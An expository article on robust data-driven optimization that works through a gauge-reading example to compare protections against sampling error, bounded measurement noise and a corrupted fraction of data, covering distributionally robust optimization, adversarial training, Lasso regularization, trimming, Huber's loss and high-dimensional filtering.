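# Protecting a learned predictor against measurement noise and corrupted data at the same time

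## What a predictor learns from, and three ways its data can mislead it

Robust data-driven decision-making, a field shared by statistics, operations research and machine learning, is the study of how to fit a model or choose an action from data that may be scarce, inexact or partly false. An investor who picks a portfolio from past returns faces this problem, and so does a hospital that trains a model on patient records. Both use past cases to make a choice that will be applied to new ones. Researchers look for choices that perform well on the new cases, and for a reliable way to estimate beforehand how badly a choice could perform on them.

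A *loss function* puts a number on how badly a decision turns out. Take a gauge whose readings run from 0 to 10, and suppose that a forecaster has to name the next value. If the forecast is x and the value turns out to be z, let the loss be the absolute error |x − z|. The record holds n = 10 readings:

2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6

For the forecast x = 4, the ten losses are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, which average 0.8. No other forecast has a lower average loss on these readings, because the middle value of a sample minimizes the average absolute error.

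The forecaster, though, cares about the *out-of-sample loss*, the average loss on new values from the true distribution, more than the average loss on old readings. Nobody observes the true distribution, so the forecaster uses the *empirical distribution* in its place, which gives each of the n data points a weight of 1/n. Here the values 2 and 6 get probability 0.1 each, 3 and 5 get 0.2 each, and 4 gets 0.4. A *cost predictor* is any rule that takes the observed data and a decision and returns an estimate of that decision's out-of-sample loss. The simplest cost predictor is the plain average loss on the data, which is 0.8 for x = 4.

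### What a good estimate has to guarantee

The plain average loss over a sample tends to underestimate the loss on new data when the same sample is used to choose the decision. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) give a short proof in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*. Suppose we draw two independent samples of the same size from the same source and find the best decision for each. On the first sample, the decision fitted to it does at least as well as the decision fitted to the second, because it is the best one for that sample. But the first sample is new data for the decision fitted to the second. So the expected loss on new data is at least as large as the expected loss on the data used for fitting, and usually larger. Several fields found this effect separately, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) list its names in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*: the optimizer's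 curse, the error-maximization effect, optimization bias and, in machine learning, overfitting.

Robust methods therefore aim for a guarantee in one direction. Write L(x) for the out-of-sample loss of decision x and ĉ(x) for the estimate. The guarantee is that, with high probability over the draw of the data,

ĉ(x) ≥ L(x) for every decision x at once.

A cost predictor that meets this condition is *robust*, meaning it rarely estimates too low. The condition must hold for every decision at once because of the selection effect just described. A predictor might be right 95 times in 100 for each decision considered alone and still be wrong far more often for the decision that ranks best, since a decision is more likely to rank best when its estimate is too low.

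This guarantee alone is very easy to meet. On a range from 0 to 10, the forecast x = 4 can never lose more than 6, so an estimate of 6 is always safe. The same reasoning gives max(x, 10 − x) for any forecast x. This rule never estimates too low, but it is useless because its lowest value is at x = 5 whatever the readings were, so a forecaster who relied on it would ignore the data. The aim is to find the smallest valid bound, which is a robust predictor whose estimate is no higher than that of any other predictor with the same guarantee, for every decision and every data set. How small the bound can be depends on what might be wrong with the data, which a method has to state before it can guarantee anything.

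### Three sources of error

*Sampling error* is the gap between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. It exists even when the gauge is perfect. Suppose the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely. Then the forecast x = 4 has an out-of-sample loss of 1.2, but its loss on the record above is only 0.8 because the record happens to contain a cluster of fours. The typical error of an average over n readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For losses that vary as much as these, it is about 0.25 with ten readings and about 0.025 with a thousand. Methods that guard against sampling error have a setting, the level r, that determines how large a gap they allow for.

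*Bounded noise* of size ρ may shift every data point by a limited amount. In the example, ρ = 0.5, as with a gauge that rounds to whole numbers, where a displayed 5 may stand for any value from 4.5 to 5.5. The shifts can go in any direction and need not be independent of one another. Some papers limit each shift separately, while others limit only the average shift, which lets a few points move a long way if the rest stay put. Bennouna and colleagues give background chatter in speech recordings and blur in photographs as everyday examples. They call this kind of error "evasion", a term from security, because an attacker can also deliberately make such small changes to the inputs of a trained model.

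A *corrupted fraction* α is a share of the data points that may take any value at all. With α = 0.1, one of the ten readings may have no connection with the true value. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, define corruption through an adversary who inspects a clean sample and replaces a fraction α of its points, where α is below one half, with arbitrary points. The adversary covers the worst case, so the definition also includes accidental errors, such as a clerk sometimes typing in the wrong field. In machine learning this is called "poisoning", and even a small corrupted fraction can do damage. Bennouna and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Nelson and others in which changing 1% of the spam labels on a set of emails was enough to fool commercial spam filters completely.

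Of the three, only sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. Collecting more readings does not remove the rounding in each one. If a tenth of all readings may be false, a record of ten thousand may hold a thousand false ones, and the estimate can converge to the wrong number. Noise that shifts readings up as often as down cancels in the average reading, but not necessarily in the average loss. For example, if half the true values are 3.5 and half are 4.5, and the gauge always shows 4, the forecast x = 4 has an average loss of 0 on the readings but 0.5 on the true values, however long the record is.

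Papers list slightly different problems. Li and colleagues name statistical error, contamination and *distribution shift*, which means that new cases come from a different distribution than the clean data. Small changes to every new case are one such shift. Noise can thus enter through either the recorded data or the cases a model is later applied to, and where it enters affects how one models the problem.

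Model misspecification is a fourth problem, easily confused with corrupted data mostly because several papers on joint protection call the corrupted fraction "misspecification". In most of statistics, *model misspecification* means that the assumed family of models does not contain the true relationship. *Robust estimation of polyserial correlation coefficients* (Welz, 2025) distinguishes the two meanings. Its model links a continuous measurement, such as income, to answers on a rating scale, and assumes that the measurement and a hidden trait behind the answers follow a joint normal distribution. If a few respondents answer carelessly, the model fails for them and holds for everyone else. Welz calls this *partial* misspecification, which is another name for the corrupted fraction, and a single bad observation can be enough to make the usual maximum-likelihood estimate arbitrarily wrong.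 If the hidden trait is not normal in the population, the model fails for the entire sample, which Welz calls *distributional* misspecification.

Giving less weight to the careless respondents can correct an estimate in the first situation. It doesn't help in the second, because no part of the data is clean, just as even exact readings can't make a straight line fit a curved relationship.

### Ambiguity sets and distributionally robust optimization

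One way to turn a list of possible errors into a cost predictor is to collect every distribution that could still be the true one, given the observed data. This collection is the *ambiguity set*. The estimate for a decision is then its worst average loss over the set, and *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) means choosing the decision for which that worst average is smallest:

minimize over x: the maximum, over all distributions P in the set, of the average loss of x under P.

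If the set contains the true distribution, the maximum loss over the set is at least the true loss for every decision simultaneously. So if the set contains the true distribution with probability 95%, all the estimates are valid simultaneously with probability at least 95%.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They place DRO between the older traditions of stochastic programming, which relies on a single distribution, and classical robust optimization, which drops probabilities and plans for the worst single outcome. For the gauge at x = 4, an ambiguity set that contains only the empirical distribution gives an estimate of 0.8, and the set of all distributions on the range from 0 to 10 gives 6. A set between these extremes gives an estimate between 0.8 and 6,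 depending on which distributions it includes.

Sets like Scarf's, which fix a few averages, include some implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Most recent work instead uses the set of all distributions within a certain distance of the empirical one. Three measures of this distance recur in the literature.

*Total variation distance* is the share of probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into another, however far it moves. If the ten readings have equal weight, moving one to a new value gives a distance of 0.1, whether the new value is near or far. Kuhn and colleagues also define it, equivalently, as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. The measure suits partly corrupted data because, if a share α of the data comes from an arbitrary source, the mixture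 lies within total variation distance α of the true distribution.

*Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into another, like sand being moved to give one pile the shape of another. Limiting this distance therefore limits the average shift. Some variants give longer moves more weight, and the most extreme, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, counts only the longest move. Limiting it limits every individual shift, so each version of bounded noise has a matching distance.

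*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how unlikely a sample with one distribution would be if another distribution had produced it, and involves no movement of probability between outcomes. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, explains it by rolling a die many times, counting how often each face comes up, and asking how probable those counts would be under a candidate set of probabilities. If the observed frequencies are pᵢ and the candidate probabilities are qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

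For the gauge, suppose the candidate gives equal odds to the values 2 to 6. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.139. Multiplying it by the ten readings gives 1.39, and e to the power −1.39 is one quarter, so the record is a quarter as probable under equal odds as under its own frequencies. Such a candidate is hard to rule out, which is why KL divergence suits sampling error.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and it can be infinite. A candidate that gives no probability to the value 6 has infinite divergence, because the record contains a 6. Giving some probability to the value 10, which the record lacks, does not make the divergence infinite. Swapping the two distributions in the formula reverses this, so candidates can no longer give probability to values missing from the sample. Kuhn and colleagues use a separate ambiguity set for each direction. They call the one that allows unseen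 values the likelihood set because, when the data can take only finitely many values, it consists of all the distributions that make the observed sample likely enough.

A change that is small by one of the three measures can be very large by another. For each source of error, the table pairs the ten readings with one version of the truth that could have produced them.

| What the truth might be | Total variation | Wasserstein | KL (observed from true) |
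|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error: the values 2 to 6 are equally likely | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Bounded noise: every true value lies 0.5 further from 4 | 1 | 0.5 | infinite |
| Corrupted fraction: one reading of 4 was really a 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

Rounding every value by half a point is a modest error, but it is the largest possible change in total variation because every coin moves. An ambiguity set with a total variation limit of 0.1 includes the false reading but not the rounding. If the limit is raised to 1, the set includes the rounding, but also every other distribution on the range, and the estimate goes back to 6. A set with a Wasserstein limit of 0.5 includes the rounding but not the false reading. Researchers have also built sets that combine the measures, such as the Lévy-Prokhorov set, which lets most of the data move a little and a small share move anywhere.

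### A case with two errors at once

Now let noise and corruption strike the same ten readings, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Nine of the true values lie 0.5 further from 4 than the gauge showed. The tenth, which the gauge showed as 4, was really 10. The true values might then be

1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 5.5, 6.5, 10

If we ignore sampling error for now and assume that these ten values match the true distribution exactly, the forecast x = 4 has a true loss of 1.85, more than twice the 0.8 in the record. The nine small shifts add 0.45 to the average, and the one false reading adds 0.6. Nothing in the record looks suspicious. A search for outliers would miss the false reading because it is among the fours, at the center of the data.

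A valid estimate for x = 4 must be at least 1.85 here, and it should stay well below 6. When we include sampling error again, the true loss can be even higher.

In practice people seldom know which errors their data contain. Bennouna and colleagues point out that a model built to withstand one type of corruption may do considerably worse under another, and that methods for handling corruption have mostly ignored sampling error. In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna, Van Parys and Lucas (2025) likewise find that existing methods may withstand sampling error, noise or corruption alone but not all three together. Amine Bennouna and Bart Van Parys had asked in 2022 whether a single cost predictor could stay robust when the sample is small, every reading is slightly off and some readings are entirely false, while remaining practical to compute and no higher than necessary.

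## Protection against bounded noise alone, and what it misses

Suppose for now that the record is long enough to ignore sampling error and that no reading is entirely false, but every reading may be off by up to ρ. Robust optimization has a simple method for this case, and much of the later work on several kinds of error at once builds on it.

### The inflated loss

If the gauge shows z, the true value lies somewhere between z − ρ and z + ρ. The forecaster can't tell where, and so assumes the point that is worst for the forecast. The *inflated loss* is the largest loss at any point within the noise range of an observed data point:

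ℓ_ρ(x, z) = the maximum of ℓ(x, z′) over all z′ within ρ of z.

The noise-protected estimate is the average inflated loss over the n data points, and the protected decision is the x that minimizes this average.

For the absolute error, the worst point is the end of the interval farther from x, so the inflated loss is |x − z| + ρ. With ρ = 0.5, each of the ten losses at x = 4 rises by 0.5, and the estimate goes from 0.8 to 1.3. The estimate rises by the same 0.5 for every other forecast, so 4 remains the best one. With squared error, the best forecast can also change. The inflated loss is (|x − z| + ρ)², which equals (x − z)² + 2ρ|x − z| + ρ². The middle term, a multiple of the absolute error, pulls the best forecast from the mean of the readings toward their median.

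Without sampling error, the true values are among the records that can be produced by shifting each reading by at most ρ. For any forecast, the loss at each true value is therefore at most the inflated loss at its reading, so the estimate is valid for every decision at once. No smaller estimate is valid, because for any given x the worst shifted record might be the true one.

Averaging the inflated loss is a form of DRO. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ρ of the empirical one, meaning every distribution obtained by moving the probability at each data point by at most ρ. An adversary may split the probability at one data point among several destinations, but this can't raise the expected loss above what moving all of it to the worst destination within reach would give. The maximum expected loss over the set is therefore the average inflated loss.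 Bennouna and colleagues derive the same equivalence by setting α = 0 in the Lévy-Prokhorov set.

### Altered inputs and adversarial training

Noise can also arrive after the model has been fitted. Suppose the records are exact, but someone alters each new case by up to ρ before it reaches the model. The loss on the altered case is then at most the inflated loss at the original one, so averaging the inflated loss over exact records estimates the worst loss on altered new cases. The formula is the same as for noisy records because the maximum covers shifts in all directions, whether from the recorded value back to the true one or from the true value to the altered one. If the records are noisy and the new cases are altered too, the two shifts can add up, so the maximum must cover shifts of up to 2ρ.

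Training a neural network on this objective is called *adversarial training*. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change to each input that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find the network weights that minimize the average of these highest losses. The label stays fixed, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. In the paper's image experiments, each pixel could change by at most a set amount.

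No formula gives the inflated loss of a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with a gradient search:

1. Start at a random point within the permitted range of the input.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result lies outside the range, return it to the nearest permitted point.
4. Repeat, then update the network's weights using the altered inputs in place of the originals.

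When the forecast for the gauge is 4, the search moves a reading of 5 straight to 5.5. If the reading were exactly 4, a search starting there would have no direction to follow, because the loss is at its lowest. Starting at a random point avoids this.

The search can return a loss below the true maximum but never one above it. Adversarial training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the noise-protected estimate, which removes the guarantee that the estimate is never too low. The support for the method is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. It ended at many widely separated points, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better, though they allow that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. In their 2017 tests, the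 best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and the network for small color photographs kept 46%. Networks also needed much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images. Adversarial training can also overfit more than ordinary training, a finite-sample problem that a later section covers.

### Limiting the average shift

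A limit on each individual shift works well for rounding errors, but less well for a gauge that is usually accurate to within 0.1 and occasionally off by 3. *Wasserstein DRO* instead limits the average shift, using an ambiguity set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance ρ of the empirical distribution.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, study this set as a guard against sampling error. They show that if extreme values are rare enough, as they are for any distribution on a bounded range, a set of suitable radius contains the true distribution with any chosen probability. However, this radius shrinks slowly as the number of data points n grows. When each data point consists of m numbers, with m above 2, the radius falls in proportion to n^(−1/m), so halving it for m = 10 takes about a thousand times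 as much data. They also find the theoretical radius too cautious in practice and recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or resampling.

The worst case over this set is a maximum over infinitely many distributions. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, turn it into a search over one number λ:

worst average loss = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + the average over data points zᵢ of max [ℓ(x, z′) − λ|z′ − zᵢ|],

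where the inner maximum runs over all possible values z′. One can read λ as a price per unit of movement. At each data point, the adversary picks the destination with the highest loss after paying for the trip, and λρ is the price of the whole allowance. For the gauge at x = 4, the best price is λ = 1. At that price no trip brings a profit, the inner maximum is just |x − zᵢ|, and the worst average is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3.

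The estimate is unchanged, but a different record can now produce it. The 6 may move to 10 and one of the fives to 6 while the other eight readings stay the same, since the total shift of 5 averages to 0.5 across the ten readings. The two estimates agree because the absolute error rises at the same rate everywhere. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) gives the general rule that, for a convex loss, the worst case exceeds the plain average by ρ times the steepest slope of the loss.

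The slope of squared error has no upper limit, so the estimate becomes infinite on an unbounded range. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show this with data that all lie at 0 and a loss of z². Moving a share ρ/D of the probability by a distance D keeps the average shift at ρ but gives an average loss of ρD, which grows without limit as D increases. The usual remedy is to limit the average squared shift, which gives long moves more weight. Gao and Kleywegt show that the estimate is infinite unless the penalty on distance grows at least as fast as the loss.

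In Wasserstein DRO, the adversary can split a data point's probability across several values as well as shift the whole point. Suppose the data consist of a single reading of 6, and the loss is 1 for values of 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Shifting the whole reading by 0.5 leaves the loss at 0. Moving one eighth of its probability to 10 uses the same average shift, since 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, but raises the expected loss to 0.125.

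Gao and Kleywegt prove that the adversary need not split a data point's probability between destinations if the loss is concave in the data, the possible values form a convex set, and the cost of moving is a convex function of the destination. Sending all of the probability to the average of two destinations, instead of splitting it between them, does not raise the moving cost, because that cost is convex, or lower the loss, because the loss is concave. The worst case then shifts whole data points by a limited average amount, which is why Bennouna and colleagues describe Wasserstein DRO as protection against noise. A loss that is linear in the data, such as the negative return on a portfolio, meets the concavity condition. The absolute and squared errors do not, although on the gauge whole shifts happen to reach the worst case. Even without concavity, the adversary never has to split more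 than one data point when a worst distribution exists.

### The Lasso penalty as protection against noise

Many fitting methods add a penalty on large coefficients, a practice called *regularization*. Kuhn and colleagues note that several popular penalties can be interpreted in terms of robustness, which helps explain why they work well in practice. The best-known case is the *Lasso*, a form of linear regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero.

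Let A be a table of inputs with one row per data point and one column per feature, b the list of outputs, and β the coefficients. Write ‖v‖₂ for the length of a list of numbers v, the square root of its sum of squares. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let an adversary add a disturbance δⱼ to each column j, of length at most cⱼ. They prove that for every β,

the maximum of ‖b − (A + Δ)β‖₂ = ‖b − Aβ‖₂ + Σ cⱼ|βⱼ|,

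where Δ is the table with columns δⱼ. The proof is short. The disturbances change the list of residuals by −Σ βⱼδⱼ, whose length is at most Σ cⱼ|βⱼ|, so the left side can't exceed the right. The adversary reaches this limit by pointing every disturbance along the existing residuals, with the sign that lengthens them. With equal cⱼ, the right side is the Lasso objective except that the length of the residuals is not squared. Squaring it changes only which penalty weight produces a given fit.

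This result can also be used to set the penalty. If the distribution of the noise in a feature is known, one can choose cⱼ so that the noise in that column exceeds it with only a small probability. The result also helps explain why some coefficients are zero. Roughly, a feature keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it remains relevant under every disturbance within the limits.

The limit cⱼ applies to a feature's whole column, across all n data points. Bennouna and colleagues restate the theorem with a limit on the disturbance to each data point, but the equality does not hold in that form. For example, suppose a model has one feature with coefficient 1, and its residuals on two data points are 0 and 2. If each input may shift by up to 1, the worst residuals are 1 and 3, with length √10 ≈ 3.16. The smallest column limit that allows all such shifts is c = √2, for which the Lasso formula gives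 2 + 1.41 = 3.41. The Lasso value is higher because a column limit also allows the whole disturbance of 1.41 to fall on the second data point. If every entry in the table may be off by up to ρ, a Lasso penalty with c = ρ√n is therefore safe, but usually more cautious than necessary.

Different noise sets lead to different penalties. In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) distinguish limits on each feature, which produce the Lasso, from a limit on the whole table, which produces a penalty on ‖β‖₂. Applying both kinds of disturbance leads to the *elastic net*, which combines the two penalties. They also treat limits on each row, or data point. These limits do give an exact penalty when the error is absolute instead of squared, because every absolute residual grows by the same amount, just as every loss on the gauge grew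 by 0.5. A textbook, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), keeps the feature-by-feature limits of the original theorem.

### Noise with a known distribution

All of these methods assume only that the noise is small. An engineer who has calibrated an instrument often knows more, such as that its errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. This knowledge can change the estimate a lot. For the ten readings and x = 4, the average squared error is 1.2. If a long record gave the same average, the average on the true values would be 0.95, because independent noise with mean zero adds its variance, here 0.25, to the average squared error. Protection against arbitrary shifts of up to 0.5 would give 2.25.

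*Efficient data-driven optimization with noisy data* (Van Parys, 2024) builds an ambiguity set for this situation. The measuring device turns each true value into a reading at random, according to a known rule, so each candidate for the true distribution determines the distribution of readings it would produce. A candidate belongs in the set if the KL divergence between the observed readings and this predicted distribution is at most r. The loss is then computed on the true values.

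With normal noise, this set is empty. The noise has a continuous distribution, so every candidate gives probability zero to the exact readings in the record, and the divergence is infinite. Van Parys therefore smooths the comparison. A candidate now qualifies if its predicted readings are close, in KL divergence, to some distribution within a small Lévy-Prokhorov distance δ of the record. The probability that the chosen decision's loss exceeds the predicted loss then falls exponentially at rate r as data accumulate. In the long run, any other method that has the same guarantee and responds continuously to the data predicts a loss at least as high, up to a margin that vanishes with δ. Smaller values of δ therefore give better methods, but no single method is best.

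Van Parys also relates this set to transport distances. If the noise has a density, the divergence splits into a KL term for the gap between the true distribution and the unobserved clean sample, and terms that compare the clean sample with the noisy readings. The main comparison term is an *entropic optimal transport* distance, which is similar to the Wasserstein distance but adds a KL term. The noise density determines the cost of moving a value, which for normal noise is proportional to the squared distance.

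Knowing the noise distribution helps only if the noise preserves enough information. For additive noise, Van Parys gives a condition, met by normal noise, for recovering the true distribution from the distribution of readings. If the loss is also bounded and changes gradually with the data, the decisions approach the best possible one as the record grows and r and δ shrink at suitable rates. Pure rounding loses too much information, because every distribution between 3.5 and 4.5 produces the same string of fours. The worst case for the gauge therefore remains 1.3 however long the record is, even though the rounding rule is known exactly.

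Computation also limits this approach. The exact reformulations assume that the true value can take only finitely many values. One of them grows exponentially with the number of distinct readings. Another uses only about one variable per distinct reading, but it requires the probability that the noise lands in various overlapping regions. The guarantee covers only readings that passed through the device, so it doesn't cover a value typed in the wrong field.

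### What one false reading does

In the earlier case with two errors at once, the forecast x = 4 had a true loss of 1.85. The noise-protected estimate of 1.3 is too low because a shift of 0.5 cannot turn the displayed 4 into the true 10. Raising ρ to 6 would allow that shift, but for every reading, and the estimate would rise to 5.6, compared with 6 if we ignored the data altogether. Limiting the average shift to 0.5 also gives 1.3. A later section works out the drawbacks of a larger radius.

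The decision can fail as well. Take a gauge without an upper limit, nine readings of 4, one false reading of 104, and squared error. The plain fit is the mean, 14.0. For a forecast x between 4 and 104, the noise-protected fit with ρ = 0.5 minimizes

0.9 (x − 4 + 0.5)² + 0.1 (104 − x + 0.5)²,

and the solution is x = 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 104.5 = 13.6. The protection has moved the forecast by only 0.4, and it has done so while treating the false reading as a real one that might be as high as 104.5. If the false value is M instead of 104, the plain fit is 3.6 + 0.1M and the protected fit is 3.2 + 0.1M, so both grow without limit. A large enough ρ would bring the forecast back to 4, but it would have to be one eighth of the distance between 4 and the false value. For M = 104 that is ρ = 12.5, and the estimated loss at x = 4 would then be about 1,406.

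With absolute error, both fits would have stayed at 4, because one reading in ten can't move the median of this record. In regression, however, absolute error doesn't guarantee protection, because the inputs can be corrupted too. Nietert and colleagues report simple regressions in which a corrupted fraction of the data drives the excess risk of Wasserstein DRO to infinity. Excess risk is how much worse the chosen decision does on the true distribution than the best available one.

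They use one such construction in their experiments, with absolute error and ρ = α = 0.1. The clean data follow an exact linear relationship. They multiply the inputs of a random tenth of the data points by a number C and the outputs by −C². They also add 0.1 to every output, which hardly matters here. The false points then lie on a different line, whose coefficients are −C times the true ones.

Errors here are in units of the average size of a true output. The true coefficients fit the clean points exactly but have an average error of C(C + 1) on the false points. The false coefficients have an average error of C + 1 on the clean points and none on the false ones. If a tenth of the data is false, the false coefficients have the lower average error over all the data when C exceeds 9. Wasserstein DRO adds a penalty of ρ times the steepest slope of the loss, and this penalty is about 0.1C for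 the false coefficients. Switching to them reduces the average error by about 0.1C², so for large C the penalty is too small to prevent the switch, and the error on clean data grows in proportion to C.

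## Protection against a corrupted fraction alone, and what it misses

A false reading adds a wrong value to a record and hides the true one. One response is to assume the worst about the hidden values, which raises the estimated loss. Another is to look for readings that don't fit with the rest and give them less weight. For now, we assume that all the other readings are exact and that the record is long enough to ignore sampling error.

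### Assuming the worst about hidden values

If at most αn of the n readings are false, the true record matches the observed one except in at most αn places, where it may contain anything. To find the highest average loss such a record could have, we take the αn readings with the lowest losses and replace each with the value that has the highest possible loss. Replacing these readings raises the average more than replacing any others would.

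For the gauge at x = 4, the ten losses add up to 8. With α = 0.1, the estimate replaces one reading of 4 (loss 0) with a 10 (loss 6), which gives (8 − 0 + 6)/10 = 1.4. The true loss would be 1.4 if the record's only error were a 10 displayed as a 4, so no smaller estimate is safe.

This is DRO over a total variation ball, the set of all distributions within total variation distance α of the empirical one. Kuhn and colleagues prove the general formula:

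worst average loss = (1 − α) × CVaR + α × highest possible loss.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst part of the cases, here the worst share 1 − α. For the gauge it is 8/9, the average of the nine highest losses. If αn is not a whole number, the adversary moves part of the probability at one data point. (A remark in the survey describes the high-loss outcomes as the ones that move, but the proof moves the low-loss ones.)

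The formula is easy to use because CVaR is itself the solution of a minimization over one number τ:

CVaR = the minimum over τ of τ + the average of max(ℓ(x, zᵢ) − τ, 0)/(1 − α).

One can therefore search for x and τ together, and the problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in x.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that, for small α, the worst case moves probability only from the lowest-loss outcome to the highest-loss outcome. The estimate is then the plain average plus α times the gap between those two losses. For the gauge, this is 0.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.4.

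The estimate depends on which outcomes the total variation set allows. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a *restricted* set, which allows only values that the reference distribution already contains. In the gauge example, the highest loss among the recorded values is 2, so the restricted estimate is 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.0. This is too low if the false reading replaced a 10.

The unrestricted estimate has the opposite weakness, because it needs a limit on the possible loss and grows in proportion to that limit. If the gauge ran to 100 instead of 10, the estimate at x = 4 would be 10.4. With no upper limit, it would be infinite for any α above zero.

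A larger α can also change the best forecast. It is still 4 at α = 0.1 but moves to 4.5 at α = 0.3, halfway from 4 to the center of the range, because three hidden values might now lie at the far end.

A safe estimate of the loss doesn't guarantee a good decision. Suppose nine readings are correctly 4 and a tenth is 10 but should also have been 4, with squared error as the loss and values between 0 and 10. The plain fit is the mean, 4.6. Total variation DRO with α = 0.1 keeps the false 10 and replaces one of the fours with a second extreme value. Its forecast is 5, with an estimated loss of 5.8. This estimate is valid because the true loss is only 1, but the unprotected forecast has a lower true loss of 0.36.

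Bennouna and colleagues point out that giving more influence to high-loss points goes against the usual strategy of robust statistics, which is to identify and suppress false points. They argue that this strategy is sound only under conditions on the true distribution, such as normality or bounded variance. Total variation DRO makes no such assumptions, so it provides no basis for calling the 10 an outlier.

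### Discounting suspicious readings

Robust statistics dates from the 1960s, and its standard model of false data comes from a 1964 paper by Peter Huber. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, write *Huber's contamination model* as

observed distribution = (1 − α) × true distribution + α × arbitrary distribution.

The false readings here are added to the true ones and don't replace any of them. If one of the ten gauge readings is false, the other nine represent the true distribution. The true loss at x = 4 is then at most 8/9, or about 0.89, which is the CVaR term without the worst-case term. The adversary described earlier is stronger because it chooses which points to replace, and that choice can distort the remaining data. The best current methods withstand this adversary too.

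These methods also differ from DRO in their aim. They estimate a quantity, such as a mean or a set of regression coefficients, with a guarantee on how far the estimate can be from the truth, whereas DRO seeks a safe upper bound on the loss of every decision.

*Trimming* is the simplest of these methods. A trimmed mean drops the αn lowest and αn highest readings and averages the rest. It trims both ends because the false readings may lie on either side. In the earlier record of nine fours and a false 104, trimming removes the 104 and one 4, which lowers the mean from 14 to 4. On the ten gauge readings, it drops the 2 and the 6 and also returns 4.

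*Huber's loss* reduces the influence of extreme readings without removing them. For an error u and a threshold t, it is

u²/2 if |u| ≤ t, and t|u| − t²/2 otherwise.

Huber's loss treats errors up to a threshold t as least squares does and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, so no single reading's pull on the forecast can exceed t. With t = 1, the forecast for the nine fours and the 104 is 4 + 1/9, or about 4.11, and it would be the same if the false reading were a million. In regression, though, this limits only the effect of false outputs. A false input multiplies the pull, and the corrupted inputs that defeat absolute error also defeat Huber's loss. Some defences for classifiers instead split the training data into parts, fit a model to each, and take a vote among the models. A later section reports their test scores.

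### Filtering in high dimensions

Trimming becomes difficult when each data point has many coordinates. Suppose there are m = 100 coordinates, each with variance 1. A typical clean point then lies about √100 = 10 from the mean, with its deviation spread over all the coordinates. A false point can lie 10 from the mean in a single direction and be no farther away than the clean points. If a tenth of the data are false points displaced in the same direction, they shift the mean by about 1. An outlier search based on distance alone would miss them, and the shift they cause grows in proportion to √m.

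Pittas and Pensia (2024) note in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* that the many-dimensional version of the trimmed mean achieves the best possible error but takes time exponential in m. In 2016, two groups (Diakonikolas, Kamath and others; and Lai, Rao and Vempala) published methods that run in polynomial time, including *filtering*.

Filtering uses the fact that false points can't move the mean far without leaving a trace in the variance. In the example, the tenth of the data that moved the mean by 1 also adds about 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 to the variance in that direction, where clean data would have a variance of 1. In outline, a filter works as follows:

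1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, and find the direction in which their variance is largest.
2. If that variance is no larger than clean data could plausibly have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score every point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove points at random with probability proportional to their scores, and start again.

When the variance is far above the clean level, the false points account for most of the total score. Each round therefore removes more false points than true ones on average, and the filter stops before it removes much of the clean data.

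The proof requires the clean points to satisfy a condition that Pittas and Pensia call *stability*. For every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − α of the clean points, the subset's mean must lie within some distance δ of the true mean, and its variance in every direction must lie within δ²/α of 1. If the clean points are stable, filtering returns an estimate within a constant multiple of δ of the true mean. Several other algorithms, including some based on convex programming and gradient descent, have the same guarantee under the same condition.

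### What makes a reading an outlier

All of this relies on assumptions about the clean data. Suppose that in a long record, a share 1 − α of the readings is 0 and a share α is some large number D. The Ds may be false, in which case the true mean is 0, or every reading may be genuine, in which case the true mean is αD. The record is the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least αD/2 in one of them. Without further assumptions, D can be arbitrarily large, and so can the error. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld make the same point about estimating the Wasserstein distance between two contaminated distributions.

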